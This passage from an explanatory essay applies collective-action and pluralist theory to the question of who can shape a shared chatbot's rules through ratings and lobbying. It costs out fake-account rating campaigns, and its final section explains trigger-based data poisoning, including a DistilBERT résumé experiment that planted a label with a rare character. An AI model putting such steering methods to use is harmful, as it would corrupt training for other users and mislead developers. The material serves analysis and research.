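The other main example began with one IBM employee, who e-mailed the chief executive about a change to the company's pensions under the subject line "Thou shalt not steal". Colleagues forwarded the message, opened discussion groups and built websites before anyone had a strategy. But the employees were defending their own pensions, which gave each of them a large stake. They also ended up with a formal organization, an affiliate of an established union with local chapters.

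Ratings fit the theory well, since users click in response to what they have just read. Companies may not even need ratings. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) used a language model to detect approval or annoyance in Google software developers' follow-up messages to a coding assistant. The model found some sentiment in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times the share that received an explicit rating. Its labels agreed with human judgment 75% of the time in a hand-checked sample. The researchers suggested using such conversations to choose training examples, which would let users contribute without deciding to.

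A user who reports that the code didn't work has given no opinion on what the assistant should do for other people. Bimber and colleagues note that Olson's theory still holds where going public is difficult, and for a rule in a shared AI, the difficult part may be forming a view in the first place.

### Acting without an organization

W. Lance Bennett and Alexandra Segerberg extended the argument in *The Logic of Connective Action* (2012). The book examines protests such as Occupy Wall Street, in which large numbers of people acted together without a membership organization directing them. In traditional collective action, a union or a party persuades people to adopt a shared position. In what they called connective action, each person shares her own version of a loose theme, such as the slogan "We are the 99 percent", and much of the coordination that organizations used to provide happens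 through the network of people sharing it.

People seem to have shared screenshots of ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 as small jokes, without needing to agree on a statement. The later #Keep4o campaign, by users who objected to losing an older model, also grew out of personal posts.

Flattery was unusually easy to personalize, though. Users can't post a screenshot of a missing warning if they don't know they should have received one. Bennett and Segerberg also allowed for mixed cases in which established organizations supply, from the background, the tools and themes that other people spread. An organized minority can therefore operate inside a movement that looks spontaneous, and outsiders may not be able to tell.

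### What a click is worth

Suppose a rating takes five seconds and a user values her time at $15 an hour. The click costs her 5/3,600 × $15, or about 2 cents. She would lose 10 cents a year if the supplement warning disappeared. If she clicks only to avoid that loss, the click is worth her time only if its probability of changing the outcome is at least about 2/10, or one in five.

No ordinary user has a chance close to that. Under the most favorable assumptions, the developer simply follows the majority of ratings and every other rater is equally likely to go either way. Even then, her click decides the outcome only if the others tie. With fourteen others, the probability of a tie is about 21%, just enough to justify the click. With 50,000 others, or one rating per thousand users, it is about one in 280, and her expected gain is less than a twentieth of a cent. If 52% of those others lean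 one way, her chance is effectively zero.

The calculation changes if she cares about other people. Users together lose $5 million a year if the warning is removed. Suppose she has no idea how the 50,000 other ratings will split and treats every possible result as equally likely. Her chance of breaking a tie is then about one in 50,000, which is worth about $100 to users as a group. She should click if she values a stranger's dollar at least one five-thousandth as much as her own. This is a strong argument for the cheap participation view, and Olson's formula leaves it out because the formula includes only what a member gains herself.

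It assumes, however, that she knows the warning is at stake. Someone reading an answer about a vitamin is much more likely to click out of habit, because she liked the answer, or because it annoyed her. Those motives don't depend on p, which is why many people click when Olson would predict that almost none would. It is also why the clicks mostly reflect whether an answer pleased the reader.

A seller can also have replies rated, and her decision is easier. Her employees would have to ask the chatbot about the supplement before rating its reply, so each rating might take a full minute, or 25 cents of their paid time. Ordinary users who have already asked their question can rate the reply for a twelfth of that. Their advantage is real but small next to a seller's $200,000 a year.

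The sellers also do not have to outnumber everyone else. Suppose 60% of the 50,000 ordinary ratings of answers with the warning are favorable. If 2,500 of the sellers' employees each add one thumbs-down, the share falls to about 57%. This would cost the companies $625 in staff time, since the low cost that helps the majority take part also makes the sellers' campaign cheaper. Whether a three-point drop would matter depends on how the developer compares answers with and without the warning, and on whether anyone asks where the extra ratings came from.

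### One person with many accounts

At a minute each, one person could submit those 2,500 ratings in about 42 hours. Because that many ratings from a single account would look suspicious, she might open several hundred accounts. If she can do this undetected, she doesn't need a coalition, so one seller could act without contacting the other nine. The bereaved mother who would pay $60,000 to keep the warning could do the same for the opposite side, and so could a bored teenager with no stake in the outcome.

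This version of the view is the most damaging to Olson's prediction. Fake accounts let one contributor pass for many, so influence depends on who is willing to lie and can spare a week, rather than on how many people organize. In a laboratory experiment, a single user shifted a small model's answers for others, which makes this possibility harder to dismiss, although that user didn't need many accounts.

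A coalition may recover its advantage if the developer looks for fake accounts. Several hundred accounts controlled by one person tend to share devices, network addresses or working hours, while several thousand employees using their own accounts share much less and are real customers. Better detection therefore hurts the lone operator more than it hurts the trade association. A developer that removes every fake account still has to decide what to do about sincere ratings that someone organized.

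*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt by Meta's researchers to filter out bad raters. They trained a successor to the company's BlenderBot 3 chatbot on conversations with the public and wanted to avoid learning from people who were trying to trick it. They classed around 30% of participants as adversarial, mainly by how many of their messages an automatic safety filter had flagged. That is a reasonable way to find people who type abuse, but it would miss a polite contractor who asks ordinary questions and marks down every answer containing a warning.

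### Noticing, agreeing and keeping it up

Clicking a button is only part of the work of collective action. Bonchek (1995), in *Do Computer Networks Facilitate Collective Action?*, divided the costs of organizing into communication (sending and receiving messages), coordination (reaching an agreement) and information (finding out what one needs to know). He thought computer networks would reduce all three. A rating button makes sending a message almost effortless, but it does much less to help people reach an agreement or find out what they need to know.

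If a user needs five minutes to learn that the developer may drop the warning and to decide whether she minds, that time is worth $1.25, sixty times the cost of the click and more than twelve times what she stands to lose in a year. The sellers don't need to spend this extra time, because following the supplement market is already their job.

Agreement is a problem too, because users give a thumbs-down for different reasons. One user may object to the warning, another may want a sterner one, and a third may think the answer was too long. Even when BlenderBot 3's users gave a reason, other people often disagreed with it. Of the messages that users had marked as nonsensical, independent raters judged 53% to be good.

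Users can't agree on a meaning inside the chatbot, either. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, found that the design of ChatGPT's feedback buttons encourages quick, individual ratings of performance and discourages collective feedback and discussion. Users couldn't revise a rating after submitting it. The design keeps fifty million strangers from conferring with each other, which ten companies can do by telephone.

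A group also has to keep going, because a developer may retrain a model many times and each new version can lose the warning. Users may keep rating answers for years, but that habit isn't tied to any particular rule. The IBM employees began with forwarded e-mails and discussion groups, but their union affiliate also relied on organizers who held local meetings and talked to people at work.

Bonchek was more hopeful. He argued that cheaper communication helps groups form, recruit and keep members, and his case studies of seven groups and movements supported this. He also noted that it allowed smaller groups to form than before. If so, the internet may have produced more organized minorities as well as larger crowds. But he found that the people who used computer networks for politics were disproportionately white, male, educated, affluent and technically skilled, so he expected easier participation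 to widen some inequalities unless access improved.

### Who takes part when it is nearly free

AI companies say very little about how many of their users rate answers, but researchers have published figures for a few systems. BlenderBot 3 was open to adults in the United States, and its figures cover people who agreed to share their conversations between August and November 2022. The figures for Google's internal coding assistant cover 372 regular users over nine weeks in 2025. *Sounding Board* (2018) describes a conversational program for Amazon's Alexa voice assistant, which asked people to rate the conversation from 1 to 5 when it ended.

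| Source | How users could rate | Share of users who rated | Share of conversations rated | Share of messages or turns rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues (BlenderBot 3) | Buttons beside each message | 31% | 19% | About 4% |
| Nam and colleagues (Google) | Buttons beside each answer | Not reported | 2% | 0.6% |
| *Sounding Board* (Alexa) | A spoken question at the end | Not reported | 43% | Does not apply |

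Few users give feedback when they have to do it on their own initiative. More than two-thirds of BlenderBot 3's users never rated anything, though many had presumably come to try out an experimental chatbot. Developers at Google left about 200 ratings in some 36,000 turns, or roughly one rating for every two people over nine weeks. Nam and colleagues attributed the low rate to a lack of motivation to interrupt work. Professionals at work are not typical of the public, and most ChatGPT use is unrelated to work, so ChatGPT's users may rate responses more often.

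Answering a spoken question takes about as little effort as pressing a button, yet 43% of the Alexa conversations received a rating. The systems and their users differ too much for a strict comparison, and the Alexa figure leaves out conversations of fewer than three turns. Still, the gap in rating rates suggests that being asked matters more than small differences in effort. A developer that asks a random sample of users to rate particular answers could hear from many people who would never have clicked a button, and a coalition couldn't choose who received the question.

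Even if people rate only a small share of answers, the total can be enormous. In June 2025 people sent about 2.6 billion messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans. If they rated answers at the same rate as Google's developers, OpenAI would collect about 16 million ratings a day. No coalition could outnumber all of those, but one concerned with a single dietary supplement could outnumber the ratings of answers about it, and would not need to do more.

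The people who click also tend to be young and male. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. More than three-quarters were under 35, 63% were men, and 41% had used AI or data science tools before ChatGPT. About 76% had given a thumbs rating, but the survey screened for people who gave feedback, so this isn't a participation rate. Among those who gave thumbs ratings, 53% said they did so in at least half of their sessions. Daily users were somewhat more likely than others to rate at all. A user who chats every day and rates in half of her sessions gives as many ratings in a year as more than 180 people who each click once.

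Only a small part of this feedback concerned how a chatbot ought to behave. The 152 respondents who had sent written comments chose expressing a social or ethical concern least often from the survey's list of main motives. Most wanted to help improve the technology, comment on their own use of it, or report a fault. About a third of the respondents who explained why they had never given feedback said they hadn't known they could.

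Petitions are a better test of the view in one respect, because a signature states what the signer wants. *Political Turbulence* (2016), by Helen Margetts, Peter John, Scott Hale and Taha Yasseri, examines online petitions to the British government. Signing took moments, yet nearly all petitions failed to gather the signatures needed for an official response, and those that did well usually grew very fast at the start. Margetts and her colleagues thought that people were influenced by seeing how many others had already signed. Easy signing made a few sudden, very large mobilizations possible but did little for most causes.

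Olson's theory has trouble explaining why a rare petition attracts a huge number of people with little at stake, and the cheap participation view has trouble explaining why most petitions don't. Chatbot ratings may be less likely than petitions to produce such a surge, because users can't see how many others have given the same rating.

### What would separate this view from Olson's

A developer could run the most direct test itself by asking a random sample of users to rate answers with and without the supplement warning, then comparing their ratings with those that volunteers left unprompted. If easy participation has removed the organized groups' advantage, the two sets of ratings should roughly agree even where a few companies have a lot to gain. If Olson is right, the volunteers' ratings should differ from the sample's specifically on those questions, in the direction the companies prefer.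 Differences in age or enthusiasm between the volunteers and the sample could also affect the ratings, so the developer would need to compare the two groups on questions where no company has an interest as well.

The developer could also require a second click from some users and show others a short notice about the disputed rule. A sharp fall in ratings after the second click would suggest that effort is the main obstacle. If the notice changed the ratings far more than the click did, ignorance of the issue would be the bigger obstacle, and making buttons easier to press would do little for latent groups.

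Researchers could also compare how often large and small groups win. Lupia and Sin's conclusion implies that large, scattered groups should now succeed about as often as small ones when they want comparable things and can reach people online. A fair count would have to include campaigns that failed, since those that spread spontaneously are easy to find afterward.

Distinguishing a lone operator from a coalition would require account records. If one person can do a coalition's work, sudden shifts in ratings on a narrow subject should trace back to a few devices with many accounts. If they instead trace back to thousands of genuine users who share an employer, a mailing list or a professional body, coalitions still have an advantage that no single person has copied.

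## The view that organized groups are legitimate representatives

Many American political scientists of the 1950s were pluralists. They thought that democratic policy came out of competition among organized groups, and that this competition gave most people's interests a hearing. They would have seen little wrong with a trade association asking thousands of real customers to rate a chatbot's answers. To a pluralist, a patients' charity that writes to an AI developer is helping people who lack the time and knowledge to write themselves. This defense holds only if such groups represent the people they claim to speak for, and it does little for people who have no group.

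### Groups that form when something threatens them

David Truman's *The Governmental Process* (1951) states the view most fully. Jack Walker's *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America* (1983) sets out the steps by which groups form. An economic or political change disturbs people's lives. They talk to one another and realize they share an interest, and if they become worried enough, they form an association. Their association may then threaten other people, who organize in turn, and the organizing continues in waves until things settle.

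Suppose a developer removes its model's warning about supplements and a few users fall ill. They find one another on a patients' forum and start a campaign, and the sellers' association responds with its own evidence. A pluralist would say this dispute is how the developer learns whom its rule affects.

Truman also thought that people have some influence before they organize. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) summarizes his argument that policymakers must heed "potential" groups, because trampling on their interests would cause them to form. Since April 2025, OpenAI has had a similar reason to guard against flattery, though no association of flattered users exists.

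Olson's objection that people may stay passive even when they know they share a threat also weakens the protection that potential groups offer. Gilens and Page pointed out that officials who understand free riding may feel able to ignore much of the population. A potential group protects its members only if the developer believes it might form, and that is less likely when the harm is hard to see.

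Robert Dahl, another leading pluralist, contrasted dictatorship, which is government by one minority, with democracy in practice, which he saw as government by many minorities rather than by the majority (Krouse, 1982, *Polyarchy & Participation*). Elections and constant competition for office increase the number and variety of minorities whose wishes leaders have to consider. Dahl thought it highly probable that any active and legitimate group in the United States could get an effective hearing at some stage. His *On Democracy* also lists the right to form independent associations among the institutions that democracy needs.

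Users of a shared AI can leave, and legislators can intervene, but no election gives the developer a reason to listen to users, as elections did for the leaders Dahl described. A pluralist who defends lobbying of AI companies therefore has to rely more heavily on competition between groups.

### What an organization can find out

A user outside any organized group who gets a dangerous answer knows only about that answer. Suppose that once in every 2,000 times someone asks how to help a person having a seizure, a chatbot advises putting a spoon between the person's teeth, which can injure them. A user who asks three times a year has about a 0.15% chance of seeing this advice that year, and if she does, she may not know it is wrong.

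If an epilepsy charity has 20,000 members who each ask three times a year, they would probably receive about 30 such answers in total. If even ten members send theirs in, the charity can see the pattern, repeat the question several thousand times to estimate the rate, have a neurologist write the correct answer, and check again after the developer changes something. The developer could do all this itself, but only if it suspected a problem with the model's answers about seizures.

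Trade bodies also have this kind of knowledge. The supplement sellers may know that they stopped using the ingredient behind the warning five years ago. The information argument therefore supports listening to groups with a commercial interest, but not believing them without checking what they say.

### The intensity argument, step by step

Pluralists also have a reason to give a small group more weight than its size alone would justify, since its members may care more about the outcome. In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), Dahl considered a minority that cares passionately about a decision and a majority that hardly minds. In *A Rejoinder* (1957), he asked whether anyone could construct rules for social decisions that take such differences in intensity into account.

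Willmoore Kendall and George Carey's *The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic Theory* (1968) describes a dinner party at which two couples are deciding how to spend the evening. Three of the four have mild preferences, but Mr. Smith is exhausted and badly wants to sit and talk. Most people would let him have his way, even if the other three agreed on bridge.

Applied to a shared AI, the argument runs as follows.

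1. Everyone whom a rule affects counts equally, so a gain or loss of a given size matters equally whoever bears it.
2. People care about a rule to different degrees, and a decision-maker can compare those degrees at least roughly.
3. A vote counts people and ignores how much each of them cares.
4. A vote can therefore go against a small group even when that group has more at stake than everyone else put together.
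5. Organizing takes time and money, so people who organize show that they care a great deal.
6. The developer should therefore give an organized group more weight than its share of users.

Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about ibuprofen, a painkiller that can harm people with kidney disease. The chatbot adds a sentence about this risk to every answer, and users can't switch it off. Fifty of them have kidney disease, and the sentence is worth $60 a year to each. The other 950 find it a slight nuisance and would each pay 50 cents a year to remove it.

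A vote would remove the sentence by 950 to 50. The patients would lose 50 × $60 = $3,000 and everyone else would gain 950 × $0.50 = $475, so the vote would leave the 1,000 users $2,525 worse off between them. In general, if m people each have a stake a on one side and M people each have a stake b on the other, the smaller side has more at stake in total when

m × a > M × b, or a / b > M / m

A 5% minority therefore has to care more than 19 times as much per person as the majority, and the kidney patients care 120 times as much.

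### Where the intensity argument fails

The same formula favors the users over the supplement sellers. Each seller has two million times as much at stake as each user, but there are five million users for every seller, so the users have more at stake in total. A group can care far more intensely than its opponents and still have the weaker claim, so a developer that hears only how much each seller stands to lose can't tell whose claim is stronger.

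Money also distorts a comparison that is meant to count people equally. A rich user might pay $60 to avoid a trivial annoyance, while a poor patient couldn't spare $60 for something that protects her health. Asking people how strongly they feel avoids this problem, but Kendall and Carey doubted that polls with answers such as "strongly" or "mildly" measure intensity in a way that a political system could use.

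People can also easily fake how strongly they feel when claims are free to make. Suppose the developer asks users what the kidney sentence is worth to them and adds up the replies. A painkiller company opens 40 fake accounts and uses each one to claim that the sentence scares its owner out of taking medicine she needs, which costs her $100 a year. The total against the sentence rises from $475 to $4,475, more than the patients' honest total of $3,000. The patients could exaggerate in reply. If everyone exaggerates and the developer caps claims at ten points, all 1,000 people will claim ten, and the count will again be 950 to 50.

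Requiring people to give up something of value in order to comment would discourage this. A user who values an hour at $15 won't use it to write a comment that might save 50 cents. But a kidney patient who thinks her comment has a one in fifty chance of deciding the matter expects to gain only $1.20, so she won't write either, unless she cares about the other patients. The hour's work screens out both sides, leaving the submissions of organizations that pay staff to write them.

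Olson's account of lobbying as a by-product undermines the remaining claim, that organizing proves members feel strongly, because people may have joined only for a helpline or a journal. A submission on behalf of 20,000 members may reflect the strong feelings of all of them or of a single policy officer. The claim is much more convincing when members did something about the rule itself, such as sending in the seizure answers.

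Kendall and Carey raised another difficulty, which would remain even if a developer could measure everything perfectly. They did not think intense preferences should win just because they are intense. Suppose 5% of users passionately oppose contraception and want the chatbot to refuse all questions about it. Their distress may be real and very strong, but they want to control what other people can find out. Adding up stakes treats their distress the same as a patient's fear of kidney failure, so a developer also has to decide which stakes should count. Kendall and Carey wanted both sides to plead their cases before something like a jury of people with no involvement in the issue. A panel of ordinary users could serve as that jury for a developer.

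According to the students' notes collected at Wikisum, Dahl concluded that constitutional rules could not solve the intensity problem, and that neither judicial review nor equal representation of states in the Senate had solved it. The Senate gives extra weight to people in small states whether or not they care more than others.

### Who gets into the competition

E. E. Schattschneider accepted that groups compete but denied that the competition was fair. In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), he wrote that the pluralists' heavenly chorus sang with an upper-class accent. Gilens and Page also credit him with observing that business groups tend to beat ordinary citizens when few people are involved and the public can't easily see the dispute. A private meeting between a trade association and an AI developer's health-policy team would meet both conditions.

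Walker's survey gives partial support. In 1980 and 1981 he sent questionnaires to 913 voluntary associations concerned with national policy and got 564 usable replies. Almost 80% of the groups said belonging to a certain profession or industry was required for membership or exceedingly important to it. Only 117 groups, about 21%, were open to all citizens.

The bias was not simply toward business, since Walker counted 201 groups whose members worked mainly for public or nonprofit bodies and 179 from the profit-making sector. He left out trade unions and companies with their own Washington offices, so his figures cover associations, not all lobbying.

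Theodore Lowi thought that competition among organized groups could corrupt the body that makes the decisions, even when many groups took part. In *The End of Liberalism* (1969) he described how legislators give agencies vague instructions, which the agencies then interpret by bargaining with the organized interests they are supposed to regulate. Each bargain looks like consultation, but over time the agency comes to serve those interests. He wanted legislators to write clear standards instead.

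Lowi's criticism also applies to a company's written rules. If a rule tells the model to be "careful" about health claims, somebody at the developer has to decide what counts as careful, and the supplement sellers will try to influence that decision. If the rule tells the model to mention every interaction listed by the national drug regulator, the sellers have much less to bargain over. But the precise rule also makes it harder for the epilepsy charity to raise a danger that the regulator hasn't listed.

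### Gilens and Page's test

Gilens and Page tried to measure how much influence different groups have on American policy. They used 1,779 cases between 1981 and 2002 in which a national survey asked people whether they favored a policy change. For each case, they estimated support among people with median incomes, who represented the average citizen, and people at the 90th income percentile, who represented the economic elite. They then checked whether the government adopted the change within four years.

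For organized groups, they counted which of a list of powerful organizations took each side. The list came from *Fortune* magazine's rankings, plus ten industries that spent heavily on lobbying. Their index was

ln(groups in favor + 1) − ln(groups opposed + 1)

where a group that was only somewhat in favor or opposed counted as half. The logarithm makes each additional ally worth less. With nobody opposed, the first supporter raises the index by 0.69 and the eleventh by only 0.09.

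They estimated how strongly each factor predicted adoption, first on its own and then with the others held constant.

| Predictor of policy change | Coefficient on its own | Coefficient with the others held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens' preferences | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elites' preferences | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups' positions | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Average citizens' preferences seemed to matter until Gilens and Page controlled for the preferences of the affluent and the positions of organized groups. After that, a change had about a 30% chance of adoption whether a small minority or a large majority of average citizens wanted it. When support among the affluent rose from 20% to 80%, the chance rose from 18% to 45%. The chance was 16% when five of the listed groups strongly opposed a change and none favored it, and 47% when groups were strongly in favor. All three factors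 together explained only 7.4% of the variation in outcomes.

Gilens and Page also compared what the groups wanted with what average citizens wanted, which matters more for whether the groups are legitimate representatives. The correlation was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. It was 0.12 for mass-membership groups alone and −0.10 for business groups. The retirees' organization AARP and labor unions tended to agree with the average citizen, while gun owners' groups tended to disagree.

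### The published rebuttals

Omar Bashir (2015) challenged the near-zero coefficient for average citizens. Their preferences and those of the affluent are so similar, with a correlation of 0.78 even after correction for survey error, that a regression has difficulty separating the two groups' influence on policy. Bashir simulated data with the same properties as the original, but set the true coefficient for average citizens at about 0.4, more than half the elites' figure. The method still estimated it as essentially zero in over 20% of trials. The problem disappeared when he lowered the correlation between the two groups' preferences.

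He also found that when the two groups disagreed, average citizens got their way roughly as often as the affluent did. Gilens published a reply to the simulation. A defender of the original study can answer the finding on win rates by saying that average citizens might win because some other powerful interest happened to agree with them. Gilens (2015) made a similar point in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, arguing against another critic, Peter Enns, that ordinary citizens may often get what they want without having caused it.

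Enns later raised a different objection, which he and the statistician Andrew Gelman discussed on Gelman's blog in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated…”?* (2026). Gilens had earlier concentrated on questions where rich and poor disagreed. Enns argued that this choice produces Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the full data vanishes or reverses in part of it.

A reader of the blog gave an example in which the government weighs the poor and the rich equally. The poor and the rich support four proposals at 20% and 20%, 30% and 70%, 70% and 30%, and 80% and 80%, so the proposals' chances of adoption are 20%, 50%, 50% and 80%. If we look only at the two proposals on which the groups disagree, both have a 50% chance. Policy then seems to ignore both the poor and the rich, although the example assumes that it responds to both.

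Gelman asked how much this changes, since Enns's own results still show that proposals are more likely to become law when the affluent like them more than the poor do. Enns replied that the old claim of near-zero responsiveness to ordinary people no longer has support, and that the remaining pattern needs an explanation and may not be an advantage for the affluent. They agreed that surveys of the top 10% or 20% reveal little about the very rich. The 2014 regression included questions on which the groups agreed as well as disagreed, so the paradox doesn't apply to it in this simple form, though Enns says that other common methods can mislead just as badly.

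These rebuttals concern the average citizen and the affluent. They do not affect the 0.04 correlation between groups and citizens, which is stronger evidence against the claim that groups represent the public as a whole.

### How pluralists can answer

A pluralist can reply that the 0.04 correlation measures the wrong thing. If organized groups exist partly to speak for intense minorities, their positions should often differ from the median citizen's. An association of kidney patients that agreed with the other 950 users about the ibuprofen sentence would be failing its members. The correlation doesn't show whether a group faithfully represents 5% of the public or its chief funder. To find out, someone would have to compare each group's position with what its members, or the people it claims to speak for, want.

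Gilens and Page also counted only powerful national organizations and big industries, which they acknowledged are a small fraction of the groups active in politics. And money may have less influence than critics fear. They cite a study by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues of 98 issues before Congress, which found only a modest tendency for outcomes to favor the side with more resources. Becker's model, in which losers push back harder as a policy becomes more wasteful, gives pluralists another reason for confidence.

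Others accept much of Schattschneider's criticism and conclude that society should build the missing groups. Joshua Cohen and Joel Rogers took this position in *Associations and Democracy*, where they proposed strengthening unions, works councils, neighborhood groups and similar bodies, and giving them a larger part in making and carrying out policy. Walker's finding that groups depend even more on money from outside their membership than on their leaders' skill at attracting members suggests that this is practical. A foundation could therefore pay for a small office to represent chatbot users, who each have only 10 cents at stake and would never fund one themselves.

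According to the Havens Wright Center's page on *Associations and Democracy* (1992), a group with an official role may lose its independence and become a means of controlling its members, and it may also turn a doubtful claim to be the only voice of its constituency into a permanent privilege. A developer that pays one disability organization for regular advice runs both risks, since the organization will be reluctant to lose the contract and the developer will have little reason to look for disabled people who disagree with the organization. Official flaggers, whose reports a platform handles first, raise the same concern.

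Research on pluralism in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people want, has mostly started from individual views. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of model, none of which requires anyone to organize: one that presents the whole range of reasonable answers, one that a user can steer toward a chosen perspective, and one whose answers match the spread of opinion in a population.

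The ibuprofen sentence shows why groups might still matter. If 5% of people want the sentence and the model matches the spread of opinion, it will appear in about one answer in twenty, which is useless to the patients and occasionally irritates everyone else. A user can steer the model toward caution only if she already knows that she needs it. Presenting all reasonable answers would include the patients' view, but somebody has to decide that it is reasonable, and an organization with doctors on its board is well placed to argue that it is. Scoring rules that reward agreement between people who usually disagree also need someone to put the proposal forward.

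### Four tests for acceptable influence

Suppose two organizations write to a developer. A patients' association reports that the chatbot tells people with kidney disease that ibuprofen is safe for them. A trade body for supplement sellers asks the developer to replace "can cause liver damage" with "some people report side effects". The developer needs tests it can apply to both groups without first deciding which one to trust, because the sellers may have a new recipe that justifies the softer wording, and the patients' association may have a sponsor that sells a competing painkiller.

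The arguments above suggest four requirements. Groups are useful partly for what they know, so their reports should be truthful. They deserve extra weight only if they speak for the people they claim to represent, so they should disclose who they are and who pays them. Truman's argument depends on groups competing, so a channel open to one group should be open to its rivals. Some people harmed by a rule will discover the harm only later, so the developer should be able to reverse the decision.

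A group can mislead a developer even if every example it reports is genuine. Suppose the patients' association sends 40 dangerous answers and doesn't mention that its staff asked 10,000 questions to get them. The developer might think the model fails constantly when it fails 0.4% of the time. That rate may still be far too high for advice about kidney failure, but it calls for a different repair than a model that gets half its answers wrong. Truthful reporting therefore has to include how the group collected its examples and how many attempts it made. The trade body should meet the same standard if it reports 40 customers whom the warning frightened for no reason.

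Disclosure can hurt the people who most need an organization. An association of undocumented migrants might report that a chatbot gives dangerous advice about emergency medical care, and publishing its members' names could expose them to deportation. The test should apply to the organization and its funding but keep members' identities private. An independent auditor could confirm to the developer that the members exist. The supplement sellers have no comparable reason to hide behind a front group with a patient-friendly name, and a developer that discovers one has good reason to disregard its submission.

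Openness to rivals fails in a less obvious way. The developer could publish the trade body's request and invite comments, and nobody might reply, because the users have no organization to do it for them. The outcome would be as one-sided as if the sellers had written the rule in private. The developer would have to seek out the other side by consulting a random panel of users or paying an independent pharmacist to argue for the warning. But it wouldn't have to give all rivals equal weight. It could read the evidence from a group that thinks spoons are good for seizures and reject it.

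Whether a decision can be undone depends on the harm it causes as well as on how easily the rule can be changed. The developer can restore the liver warning in an afternoon if it sits in the system prompt, though it may need another round of training if the change went into the model's parameters. Neither fix will help someone whose liver failed in the meantime. An unnecessary warning wastes a few seconds of many people's time, and the developer can remove it whenever it likes. So the sellers should have to produce stronger evidence than the patients, even if both groups are honest, named and open to challenge. If the evidence for the new recipe is good but incomplete, the developer could keep the warning, add that it may not apply to newer products, and set a date to review the question.

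## How small a coordinated group can change a trained model

A developer can apply tests like these to a group that writes to it, but a group can also change the data the model learns from without contacting the developer. Computer scientists call this algorithmic collective action. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) worked out how large a group must be for this to succeed in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*. In their main experiment, changing less than half a percent of the data was enough.

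### The model and its bound

Suppose a firm trains a model to sort examples into categories. A share α of the people who supply the data form a group and alter their own examples in an agreed way. The firm trains on everything together, so it learns from the mixture

P = αP* + (1 − α)P0

P0 is the data people would have supplied anyway, and P* is the group's altered data. If α is 0.01, one example in a hundred comes from the group.

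The group wants the model to connect a cue, such as an odd character in a document, with a label of the group's choice. Each member adds the cue to her example and gives the example that label. Success, S(α), is the probability that the finished model gives the chosen label to an ordinary example once someone adds the cue to it. Hardt and colleagues proved that

S(α) ≥ 1 − [(1 − α)/α] × [((1 − ε)Δ + ε)/(1 − 2ε)] × ξ

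The right-hand side is a floor, so a group may do better than the formula guarantees. It has four ingredients.

- (1 − α)/α is the number of ordinary examples for each of the group's examples.
- ξ is an upper limit on the share of ordinary examples that already contain the cue. A rare cue has a small ξ.
- Δ is how strongly ordinary examples with the cue favor some other label over the group's. It is 1 if they always carry the same rival label.
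- ε is how far the firm's model falls short of the best possible one for its data. It is 0 for a perfect model.

Suppose the cue appears in one ordinary example in a thousand, those examples always carry a rival label, and the model is perfect. The middle factor is then 1. If a group has 0.1% of the data, there are 999 ordinary examples for each of its own, so the floor is 1 − 999 × 0.001 = 0.001, which guarantees almost nothing. If it has 1%, there are 99, and the floor rises to 1 − 99 × 0.001 = 0.901. With a slightly worse model (ε = 0.05), the floor for the 1% group falls to 0.89.

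The rarity of the cue matters as much as the size of the group. If 5% of ordinary examples contained the cue, the group with 1% of the data would have no guarantee of success, and it would need a third of all the data to guarantee a success rate of at least 90%.

For a perfect model, the formula has a simpler form. Let G be the number of examples the group supplies and B the number of ordinary examples that contain its cue. The total amount of data cancels out, leaving

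S ≥ 1 − Δ × B/G

A group therefore has to outweigh only the ordinary examples on its own subject. In the supplement case, 50,000 ordinary users a year rate answers that carry the warning, and 60% of them approve. The gap between approval and disapproval, Δ, is 0.2, so the sellers have no guarantee until they supply more than 10,000 hostile ratings, and they need 100,000 for a floor of 90%. If a new product has only 20 ordinary ratings, all favorable, 200 hostile ratings give the same floor. These figures are only a rough guide, because a chatbot doesn't sort examples into two categories, but they show why a small group would do best on a subject that few other people rate.

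### The résumé experiment

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on 29,783 résumés from a website for freelancers. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on 25,000 of them to predict which of ten computing skills each person had. They simulated the group by inserting an unused dash-like character after every twentieth word of some training résumés and changing the labels on those résumés to a skill they had chosen. Altering fewer than 125 résumés was enough to make the model consistently predict that skill when they added the character to the other 4,783.

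When the group could change only the text, it had to alter about 10% of the résumés that already had the target label, or between 1% and 5% of all the data, depending on how common the label was. Even then, it could get the label onto the model's list of predictions but couldn't reliably make it the top one. Someone who rates a chatbot's answers falls between these two cases, because she controls the question and the rating but not the answer.

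Longer training made the model easier to steer. Scrambling the labels on some ordinary résumés also made it easier, because the group then had less to compete with. These results suggest that a group has the most influence when the model is trained for longer and the other data on the subject is inconsistent.

The experiment is now old, and it concerned a narrow task. If ChatGPT's users give about 16 million ratings a day, as estimated earlier, OpenAI collects 25,000 ratings in under three minutes.

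Hardt and colleagues also returned to Olson's question of why anyone would join. Suppose joining costs c, and members get a benefit equal to the group's success, S(α), while outsiders get a fraction γ of it. Joining pays if S(α) − c > γS(α), or

S(α) > c/(1 − γ)

If joining costs 0.1 and outsiders get half the benefit, people should join once the group's success exceeds 0.2. From then on the group sustains itself, so a sponsor who pays the early members can stop paying. But when a group changes a rule in a shared AI, outsiders get nearly the whole benefit. If they get 95% of it, the threshold rises to 2, which the group can't reach because success can't exceed 1. If joining costs only 0.01, the threshold returns to 0.2. The experiment shows that a small group can succeed, but it doesn't show that one would form to change a rule for everyone, because the résumé trick helped only people whose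 résumés contained the character.

### When groups cancel out and when they add up

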